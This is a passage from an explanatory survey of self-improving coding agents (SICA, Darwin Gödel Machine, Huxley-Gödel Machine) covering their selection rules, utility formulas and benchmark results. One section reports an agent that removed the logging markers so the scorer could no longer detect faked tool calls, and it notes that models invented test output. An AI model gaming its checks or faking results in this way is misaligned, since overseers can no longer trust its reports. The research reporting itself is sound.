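Gödel Agent edited itself with tools made for that purpose, and Yin and colleagues tested it on questions and puzzles. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, a general coding agent that uses one set of tools both to fix bugs in other people's projects and to rewrite its own Python code, including its prompts. The weights of the models it calls don't change. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that as SICA got better at coding, it would also get better at improving itself.

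In the main experiment, SICA's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but much of it came from speeding up an initial agent that was slow and had five minutes for each task.

### A round of self-editing

The starting agent could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and use a calculator. A main agent divided each problem and passed the parts to sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent returned only its result, which kept the main agent's prompt short. Another model call, the overseer, read a log of the work about every 30 seconds and could send an agent a message or stop one that kept repeating the same steps.

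Robeyns and colleagues call this starting agent sophisticated, while the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, describes it as a minimal agent that "can just about perform the meta-improvement task". Both descriptions are fair, because the agent had plenty of structure but could edit files only by overwriting them whole, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent.

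Each round has three steps:

1. The loop tests the newest version on every benchmark and stores the results in an archive.
2. It picks the version with the highest utility so far.
3. That version reads the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code, which becomes the next version.

This rule is greedy, and the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments later included an ablation that used a similar one. The agent can change anything inside itself, but the loop and the rule stay fixed.

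Robeyns and colleagues published a log of one self-editing session. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked up the problems they had done best and worst on, and consulted two reasoning agents. It then recommended a tool for summarising edits. A coding sub-agent wrote the tool, tested it and fixed the errors, and a second one checked the result. The session took about ten minutes, though others could take an hour. The agent edited its code with a tool that changes only selected lines. The starting agent lacked this tool, so an earlier improvement apparently helped with a later one.

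The overseer has instructions to step in if the agent tests new tools inside the running program. The agent should instead start the edited copy or write a separate test script. That way a bad edit breaks only the copy, whereas Gödel Agent sometimes broke the code it was running on. But the overseer is also part of the code that SICA may edit, so a version could in principle weaken it, though none of the changes that Robeyns and colleagues list did so.

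### What counts as the best version

SICA's utility function combines the benchmark score $p_{\text{score}}$, between 0 and 1, with the cost in dollars and the time in seconds for each problem:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right).$$

Take an invented agent that solves half its problems, at an average of $2.50 and 120 seconds each, and never runs out of time. Its utility is

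$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.5875.$$

Suppose the agent now edits itself to check every answer twice. It solves 60% of the problems, but each one takes 210 seconds and costs $4. Its utility falls to $0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525$, so the loop selects the old version. With these weights, gaining 10 points of score raises utility as much as cutting $2 or one minute per problem.

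The loop stops the agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility for that problem. An agent that gives up at once, at no cost, therefore gets a utility of 0.5, which is more than it would get for having the right answer when time runs out. That would get at most 0.375, because the time term is zero and the rest is halved. Again, nothing in the list of changes suggests that SICA exploited this incentive.

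### What SICA built

The main experiment was a single run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model calls. SICA ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), and its reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues tested each version on four benchmarks. One was a fixed random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and another was 50 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SICA built the other two itself, with human prompting. In one, the agent edits a file to match a later version from the project's history, and in the other it finds where a symbol, such as a function name, is defined.

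| Version | Change | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17% |
| 1 | Editor that picks a method for each edit | 14% |
| 2 | Quicker tool for overwriting files | 17% |
| 3 | Editing with diffs (lists of lines to remove and add) | 22% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the diff checker | 38% |
| 5 | Tool that summarises relevant code | 30% |
| 6 | Clean-up of the editor's inputs | 37% |
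| 7 | File tracking, to verify edits | 33% |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 27% |
| 9 | Symbol locator that parses the code | 47% |
| 10 | Direct routing of file-editing tasks | 46% |
| 11 | Special handling of files above 100 KB | 44% |
| 12 | Locator that combines text search with parsing | 44% |
| 13 | Diff output trimmed according to context | 27% |
| 14 | Less parsing in the combined locator | 53% |
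| 15 | Not listed | 51% |

(Fifty tasks attempted once each can only give even percentages, so some tasks may have gone unscored or counted more than once.)

Ten of the 14 listed changes concern file editing, and the other four concern finding code. The two purpose-built benchmarks test these same skills, so the choice of benchmarks probably influenced the agent's changes a lot. Robeyns and colleagues also found it hard to get original ideas out of the agent, and saw that its early ideas often led to variations on the same theme. If the agent fixated on a poor idea early in a run, such as caching open files, the run tended to stay poor. The README lists reducing the variance between runs as future work. Only one main run has been published, so nobody can tell whether 53% is typical.

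The curve has three large jumps, and the changes explain them unevenly.

SICA's score rose from 22% to 38% at version 4, but that version's change only made some of SICA's own tests easier to maintain, which should not help it fix bugs in other people's code. The 16-point rise is also less than two standard errors for two separate sets of 50 tasks. Still, versions 0 to 3 averaged about 18% and versions 4 to 8 averaged 33%, so something probably did improve. The earlier editing tools may be the reason, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

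Version 9 is the most convincing case. Its locator parses Python code into a syntax tree, which records the role of each piece of code. The locator can therefore find the definition of a function called `copy` without the comments and unrelated variables that a text search would also return. The SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% and stayed near 45% for the next three versions, and the score for finding symbols rose from 33% to 40%. Robeyns and colleagues note that the locator may have benefited from the benchmarks being mostly in Python.

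Version 14 was probably built on version 12, not version 13, so the jump from 27% to 53% between versions 13 and 14, which looks like the largest, probably overstates the gain from a single change. A rough utility can be calculated from the published averages by weighting the four benchmarks equally and ignoring timeouts. By this estimate, version 12 was the best candidate when the loop chose version 14's parent, and version 14's change modifies version 12's locator. If version 12 was the parent, the gain was 9 points, or about one standard error. Version 14's estimated utility is 0.66, just below version 12's 0.67, because it was slower and cost more. The loop may therefore never have ranked version 14 first, even though its 53% is the headline score.

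### How much of the rise to believe

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores below the model's actual ability, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster, cheaper editing. Suppose a 3,000-line file holds 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the model writes 80 a second. Overwriting the file would take 375 seconds, so the agent would run out of time even with the correct fix.

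Zhang and colleagues report that the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve 53.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified when it ran in OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, a scaffold built by people. This matches SICA's best score, but partly by coincidence, because the test conditions differed and SICA could also use o3-mini. Still, SICA seems to have turned a scaffold that limited the model into one about as good as skilled engineers had built.

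The reported scores come from the same 50 tasks used to choose between versions, and Robeyns and colleagues did not test the winner on held-out tasks. The winner's 53% may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 16 scores. The agent could also look up which problems earlier versions had failed and design its next edit around them. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole 36-point rise, which is about four standard errors for samples of this size. It is unknown how much of the rise would carry over to new tasks.

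Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, used one set of tasks to choose scaffold edits and another to report results. Averaged over 12 runs, the chosen agents beat the starting scaffold on the held-out tasks by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model and benchmark. The scaffold was much simpler than SICA's, little more than a prompt and a loop that tests a solution and retries once, and the tasks were short exercises. So the smaller gains don't measure how inflated SICA's were, but they give an idea of what a cleaner test can find.

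*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reran SICA's method with different models and the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5-mini did the tasks. The score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 40% to 50%, a gain of six tasks. The run stalled after 360 of its planned 800 task attempts because the agent kept sending the model more text than fit in its context window. With other models, SICA completed a run on Polyglot, where the score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%. The method therefore works outside its original setting, but it gained far less with a better starting agent.

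### Little to add to a strong model

SICA's other scores changed much less. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 65% to 71% by the last version, but that gain is within one standard error for 50 problems, and several versions in between scored below the starting agent. File editing, which had less room to improve, rose from 82% to 91%. Finding symbols rose from 35% to 40%, and Robeyns and colleagues blame the low scores on faulty tasks, some of which asked for definitions in libraries that weren't installed.

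A further experiment tested SICA on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The agent wrote itself a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several kinds of answer checker, but its average score hardly improved. The o3-mini model alone, set to reason at length, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The full agent averaged 76% across the two, so the scaffold appears to have made the model slightly worse.

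In the logs, the main agent often just handed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a chain of thought that the model had learned in training, but they did not test this by removing the steps. A simpler explanation would account for most of the result. Better file tools don't help with a self-contained question that the model can already answer. To fix a bug in a large project, the agent has to find the right file, edit it and run tests, and the model depends on its scaffold for that.

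Later coding agents similarly gain less from self-modification when the starting agent is already good. Wang and colleagues' own system started at 40% and gained 16.7 points. After they improved the starting scaffold, which raised the initial score to 53.2% with the same model doing the tasks, the system gained 8.2 points on the full benchmark. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a newer model solved 68.3% of 60 tasks with the starting scaffold, and two methods of self-modification added 5 and 10 points.

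This decline is partly because an agent that starts at 68% has fewer failures left to fix. SICA fixed the equivalent of 43% of its starting agent's failures. The figures are 28% and 18% for Wang and colleagues' two runs, and 16% and 32% for the two methods in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. The decline is less steady by this measure, and the runs also differ in their models, budgets and tasks.

A weak model can also limit the gains. Zhou let a frozen model rewrite its scaffold for a set of text-based games. The model played with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably gave the scaffold more room to improve its scores. Progress scores rose by 15 to 39 points in four moderately hard games, but did not improve in NetHack, a long dungeon game that was too hard for the model.

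## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents that edit their own code

SICA builds every new version on the best one so far. Even if changes to that version bring no improvement, or it ranked first through a lucky score, SICA keeps building on it until another version beats it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that still works and can build on any of them. Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, released the system in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced his proofs with benchmark tests. "Darwin" refers to the way versions vary, are tested and leave descendants.

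In the main experiment, the starting agent solved 20.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, and its best descendant solved 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, swapped in other models, and tested the best agents on a benchmark not used in the search.

### How a new agent enters the archive

A run begins with one agent and makes 80 more. Each new agent goes through the same steps:

1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working children.
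2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studies the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

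In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) passed the last step. The rest had broken something they needed to edit code.

### Choosing a parent

Let $\alpha_i$ be the score of agent $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $n_i$ be the number of its children that can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues give each agent a weight and turn the weights into probabilities:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

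The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and reaches one half at a score of 50%. Between 20% and 50%, each extra 10 points roughly doubles it. The second factor is smaller for agents with more working children. Agents with a perfect score are excluded because they have no failures to learn from.

Here are the probabilities for an archive of three invented agents:

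| Agent | Score | Working children | Sigmoid | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 3% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 71% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 26% |

B is the most likely pick under this rule, because C already has four working children and B has none. A greedy rule would always pick C. Suppose B is picked and produces a working child, D, that also scores 40%. B's weight then halves to 0.134, while D has a weight of 0.269 and becomes the most likely next parent, at 52%. The search therefore tends to follow a new branch as long as its scores don't drop, though agent A always keeps some chance of being selected.

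The weights depend on noisy scores. If luck had raised B's result from 24 of 60 tasks to 28, its score would be 46.7% and its weight would be about 55% higher. A rule that always picked the highest-scoring agent could keep choosing an overrated one, but the Darwin Gödel Machine lowers an agent's weight as it produces more working children.

However, the formula ignores broken children. An agent loses no weight when its self-edits fail, so the system may keep selecting an agent that is good at benchmark tasks but bad at editing itself.

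### Where the ideas come from

The system has o1, not the agent, choose each improvement. It gives o1 the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the bug report, the agent's patch (its proposed change to the project), the hidden tests and the test results. On Polyglot, the system draws the failed task at random from those the parent got wrong or left unanswered, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which re-analysed the logs Zhang and colleagues released.

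Following its prompt, o1 lists possible improvements, picks one that should have a large effect, and writes it up as a GitHub issue. The parent agent then works on that issue in its own code, as it would on a SWE-bench task in another codebase. An agent that is better at fixing bugs should therefore carry out o1's proposals more reliably, but the proposals themselves improve only to the extent that the agent's logs are more informative.

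SICA reads its own archive and decides for itself what to change. Zhang and colleagues write that the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle do the same, but that they used o1 for this step because it reasoned better than the other models available. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes the step as handcrafted for coding benchmarks and argues that this limits the system in other fields. The prompt for o1 contains a lot of human advice, such as that new tools should work in any project, that the agent's code must not contain endless loops, and that the workflow shouldn't force the model to use a particular tool. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues added a warning about specific formatting mistakes in tool definitions.

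Showing o1 the hidden tests is risky because its proposals could put the answers into the agent's code. The prompt tells o1 not to propose improvements specific to one issue or project, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and edits by hand. The SWE-bench agent's good results on Polyglot are stronger evidence against memorisation, since answers to SWE-bench tasks would be useless there.

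The models' weights, the selection rule, the archive and the tests also stayed fixed. The selection rule and the archive are ordinary code, which a coding agent could edit. Zhang and colleagues kept both fixed because judging a new selection rule means running a whole search with it, which they estimate could take exponentially more computing.

### Tests in stages

On SWE-bench, the search tests broken agents on just 10 tasks and only the few best on more than 60. The first 10 tasks all come from Django, a web framework. The next 50 come from a ready-made smaller version of the benchmark and are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a program for writing documentation. The full sample of 200 covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, with 153 tasks from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The headline score therefore mostly measures how well the agent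 fixes problems in Django.

The Polyglot run used a stricter filter. Only agents that solved at least five of the first 10 tasks were tested on 50 more. The best agents eventually solved about 40% of those 50. If the first 10 tasks were typical, an agent with that success rate would have had only a 37% chance of passing the filter. The run may well have failed to recognise some good agents, although they stayed in the archive and could still become parents.

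Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the self-edits in both experiments. It also did the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini did the Polyglot tasks.

### What the agents built

Six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues published all of them, in what appears to be the order in which the agent's ancestors made them:

1. Before finishing, the agent checks its patch. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.
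2. The file tool can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The file tool can replace a particular string. This command took the place of overwriting the whole file.
4. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a language model to choose the best.
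6. Each new attempt can see the earlier patches and their test results. The agent consults the language model only if several patches tie for the highest test score.

All of these are familiar techniques, and like SICA's changes, several concern file editing. The details of implementation mattered a lot. Two agents in the archive received proposals for finer-grained editing. Node 6 kept the old overwriting command, added settings for editing by line or by token, and scored 23.3%. Node 24 added the string-replacement command in the list above, which makes a change only if the old string occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The agent also wrote five tests for the command. Node 24 scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it.

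The two scores are not a controlled comparison of the two tools, because the agents may have differed in other ways and probably attempted different numbers of tasks. But node 24's score gives a rough idea of where the gains came from. With line ranges and string replacement in place, the score had risen by 20.5 of its eventual 30 points, and the remaining three edits added about 9.5.

Part of the gain also came from doing more work on each task. The final agent can attempt a task three times and test every attempt, whereas the starting agent tried once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones. They didn't remove the features one at a time, so it's unclear how the starting agent would have scored with three attempts and its original tools.

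The best agent on Polyglot has similar features. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each, and feeds a detailed analysis of the results into the next attempt. Its file tool can show line ranges, replace strings, insert text and undo an edit.

One of its ancestors also introduced a small bug. The original insert command put new text before a given line. The ancestor changed it to put the text after the line, but the tool still accepts no line number below 1, so the command can no longer add anything above the first line of existing text. The agent could do this in other ways, and the bug evidently didn't stop it from becoming the best agent in the run. An agent can score well on a benchmark despite faults like this if the tasks rarely expose them.

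### The scores

The agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as that of a good human-built scaffold. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, which used the same Claude model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. Closed-source commercial agents scored higher than both.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then tested the starting agent and the winner on all 225 tasks, including those 50. The starting agent solved 14.2% and the winner solved 30.7%. If the winner again solved 38% of the 50 search tasks, it solved about 29% of the other 175. The gain on tasks that had no influence on the search was therefore roughly 14 points, compared with 24 on the tasks that did. The winner still scored well above Aider under the same one-attempt rule.

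Zhang and colleagues ran the system three times on Polyglot. The best scores averaged 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures only fit runs that solved 19, 21 and 21 tasks, so the 38% reported above matches the weakest run. The similar scores show that the search can reach this level repeatedly with this benchmark and these models. All three runs used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the score would vary with different ones.

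The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no repeat of the SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for testing. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. If all 41 working agents attempted 60 tasks, those tests cost more than $14,000.

### Taking the system apart

Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, even those to its improved descendants, so the improver stayed fixed, as in ADAS. In the second, the parent was always the highest-scoring agent, as in SICA. In the third, there was no archive, and each edit was made to the latest version that still worked. The Polyglot scores are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

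| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy parent selection | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The run without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. This is weaker evidence for keeping old versions than it appears, because the ablation also removed selection by score. Each working version became the next parent, however badly it scored, so later versions had to build on any harmful edit. Undoing changes that lower the score, as the success-story algorithm does, would have protected against this without any branching.

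Greedy selection is a better test of branching, because the greedy system could still return to an old version if that version had the highest score. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues explain this by pointing to two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A greedy search would have abandoned the line at both points, but the archive let the system continue it and eventually find an agent that beat all the earlier ones.

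They call such agents stepping stones, meaning versions that are worse themselves but make later improvements possible. Some of the dips could instead be noise, because with 60 tasks, an agent as good as its parent will often score several points lower. The archive would still help in that case, but only by giving an underrated agent a second chance. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single line of descent, but retesting the agents on more tasks would be a simple way to find out.

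*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* reports that the released logs contain only one run on each benchmark for the full system and for each of the two ablations, one with a fixed improver and one without an archive. The Polyglot run without an archive is incomplete. The budgets also differed on SWE-bench, where each ablation cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system.

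The extra cost probably came from testing. In each of these ablations, only 26 of the 80 new agents (32.5%) could still edit code, compared with 41 for the full system. The full system therefore had more agents to put through the longer tests, and more chances for one to score highly. Producing more working agents is an advantage, but it also makes best-of-many bias somewhat larger for the full system than for the ablations.

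### Changing the model, the benchmark and the language

An edit might help only with the model or tasks used during the search. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared, under new conditions, the starting agent with the best agent from each run. The first row for each search in the table shows the original conditions.

| Search | Tested on | Model doing the tasks | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
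|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
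| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models. It gained even more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, than with the model used in the search. This was partly because the newer model did badly with the starting scaffold, solving 19.0% of the tasks, one percentage point less than its predecessor. The scaffold was evidently holding it back, and the better tools removed that limit. With o3-mini, the gain was much smaller, at about two standard errors.

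The same agent also gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, which had played no part in its search. The agent that the system had developed on Polyglot gained only slightly more. This is the best evidence in the paper that self-modification found generally useful features and did not just fit the agent to a benchmark.

The Polyglot agent did much worse. With the two Claude models it gained 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks out of 225. The standard error of each score is about 3 points, so these gains are indistinguishable from no gain, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The starting agent solved 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the best agent solved with o3-mini, so changing the model helped as much as 80 rounds of self-modification. The 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench is also small, and would be about one standard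 error if the two agents had attempted separate sets of tasks.

It isn't clear why the two agents differ so much, since both can view line ranges, replace strings and try a task several times. Perhaps the Polyglot search mostly fixed weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share. This explanation would fit the low starting score with o3-mini, but nobody has tested it by removing features.

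Zhang and colleagues also ran a Polyglot search on Python tasks alone and tested the resulting agent on the other languages. Compared with an agent developed on all the languages, it did slightly better on Python and slightly worse on the others, where it still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider. Most of what it had learned about solving exercises therefore didn't depend on the language.

### A perfect score for hiding the evidence

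In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different goal. They had noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its output as ordinary text without running the command. In one case, the invented output reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the fake output stays in the conversation, so the agent later relies on it as evidence that its code has passed the tests.

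The new goal was to stop this. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points per task, with credit for not faking any tool use and further credit for using real tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

To detect faked tool calls automatically, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitates earlier tool calls tends to copy the markers too, so the scoring program counted a fake whenever markers appeared in text the model wrote itself.

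After 150 iterations, the archive held two agents with high scores. One reached its score of 1.67 legitimately. The agents in its lineage first improved how they recorded tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting output from the model's text when no tool had run.

The other agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits but had not solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool use in a different format, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model therefore had no markers to copy, and the scoring program found no fakes, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

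Eurisko's H59 and the parity programs in STOP had also scored well by exploiting how their results were measured. Here the fault was harder to avoid, because the measurement relied on code the agent could edit. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agent during its self-edits, and they report that cheating was more common when they didn't. But the agent could still alter the records that the program read.

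Zhang and colleagues found the cheat by reading the agent's edits, which the archive preserves. This was easy because there were only two edits, both short. The researchers also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and they warn anyone who runs the published code that an agent's edits could be destructive even if they aren't malicious.

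## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and its successors: choosing which agent to modify next

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that agents that solve more tasks will also have better descendants. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), rates an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. Several systems from 2026 were designed to reduce the amount of testing, which is the most resource-intensive part of the search.

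### Good scores and poor descendants

Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, ran SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM, then examined the finished tree of agents from each run. For every agent, they compared the best score among its descendants with the score that SICA or the Darwin Gödel Machine would have used to judge the agent itself. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the system and the benchmark. High-scoring agents tended to have better descendants, but with many exceptions.

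Noise probably explains part of this weak relationship. The scores come from small sets of tasks, and random errors lower a correlation even if the underlying abilities match. An agent with many descendants is also more likely to have one that scores high, however good it is at editing. For these reasons, the correlation can't be used to measure how much coding ability and the ability to self-improve differ. But a system has to choose parents using noisy scores, so a weak correlation is a practical problem whatever its cause.

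### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. HGM takes the idea, and its name, from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected result of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E\left[\ \max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\, a)} U(a')\ \right].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree, $a$ is the agent, and $\pi$ is the rule the system follows for the rest of its budget. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the agent's clade in that tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. The formula assumes that the system can recognise the best agent at the end. The value depends on the remaining budget, so an agent that needs five more edits to become good has little value if the budget allows only two more.

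Nobody can calculate an average over all the ways a search might continue, so HGM pools the results it already has. Let $n^C_s(a)$ and $n^C_f(a)$ be the numbers of tasks that the agent and its descendants have solved and failed. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_s(a)}{n^C_s(a) + n^C_f(a)}.$$

This estimate is an average over the clade, whereas the definition concerns the clade's best agent. HGM reduces the difference by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. But an agent with one excellent descendant and several poor ones can still get a low estimate.

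To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, which would have made the prediction too easy. When they gave more weight to agents with more test results, the estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, it was 0.51 and 0.87. The SWE-bench advantage is therefore much less certain, because the unweighted correlations for the other two systems were 0.44 and 0.41. Each system's figures also come from its own tree, so the comparison isn't direct.

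### Choosing a branch by random draw

HGM chooses parents by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain success rates. For each agent, the system draws a plausible success rate at random, based on the clade's results so far, and then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has widely varying draws, so it sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself. The draws come from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate:

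$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + n^C_s),\ \tau(1 + n^C_f)\big).$$

The factor $\tau$ controls how much the draws vary. The table shows an invented tree with $\tau = 1$. A is the starting agent, B and C are its children, D and E are children of B, and F and G are children of C.

| Agent | Tasks it solved | Tasks its clade solved | Average draw | Standard deviation of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47% | 6 points |
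| B | 7 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 44% | 9 points |
| C | 4 of 10 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 53% | 9 points |
| D | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 33% | 13 points |
| E | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 33% | 13 points |
| F | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 58% | 14 points |
| G | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 58% | 14 points |

A greedy system would edit B, which has the highest score. HGM counts the failures of B's children against B, so F and G are the most likely choices. Suppose the draws are 49% for A, 41% for B, 58% for C, 27% for D, 38% for E, 66% for F and 52% for G. HGM picks F, which edits a copy of its own code to produce a new agent, H.

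Suppose H then fails the first four tasks it attempts. These failures also count against F, C and A. F's clade drops from 6 of 10 (60%) to 6 of 14 (43%), and C's drops from 53% to 47%. G's results haven't changed, so G becomes the most likely next parent.

In the example, F and G had no children at first, so their estimates were just their own scores. HGM can therefore still overrate a lucky new agent until that agent's children have attempted some tasks.

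HGM separates editing from testing. To choose which agent to test, it makes a similar draw for each agent, based on that agent's own results, and gives the chosen agent a single task. After four failures, H's average draw is 17%, so H is unlikely to get a fifth task. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have given H all ten tasks in the first stage of testing.

HGM edits an existing agent to add a new one if the tree has no more than $N^{0.6}$ agents, where $N$ is the number of task attempts so far. Otherwise, it runs a test. After 800 attempts, this rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 attempts each.

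The factor $\tau$ equals the total budget divided by what remains. When a tenth of the budget is left, $\tau$ is 10, and the standard deviation of F's draws in the table would shrink from about 14 points to 4.5. The search explores widely at first and later concentrates on the branches with the best records.

At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, set so that the true rate has only a 1% chance of being lower. This estimate is about 34% for an agent that solved 7 of 10 tasks and about 42% for one that solved 34 of 60, so HGM would return the second agent despite its lower score. This reduces best-of-many bias but doesn't remove it.

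### When the measure would reproduce a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and the system earns no reward along the way.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
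- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the Gödel machine has one parent and one child at a time and chooses which to edit next. When the budget runs out, it returns one of the last two agents. Because it can't go back to earlier agents, all the consequences of its choice lie within the chosen agent's clade. Clade metaproductivity therefore measures the full value of the choice, so the machine should pick the agent with the higher clade metaproductivity, or keep the parent if the two are equal.

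The assumptions remove most of the obstacles to building the original machine, such as the computation needed to search for proofs. True clade metaproductivity would also be extremely hard to calculate, because that requires knowing how the rest of the search is likely to go. The theorem is a good reason to try to estimate the measure, but its guarantee does not cover the pooled average that HGM uses.

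### What HGM gained

Wang and colleagues gave HGM, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine the same starting agents, models and limit of 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
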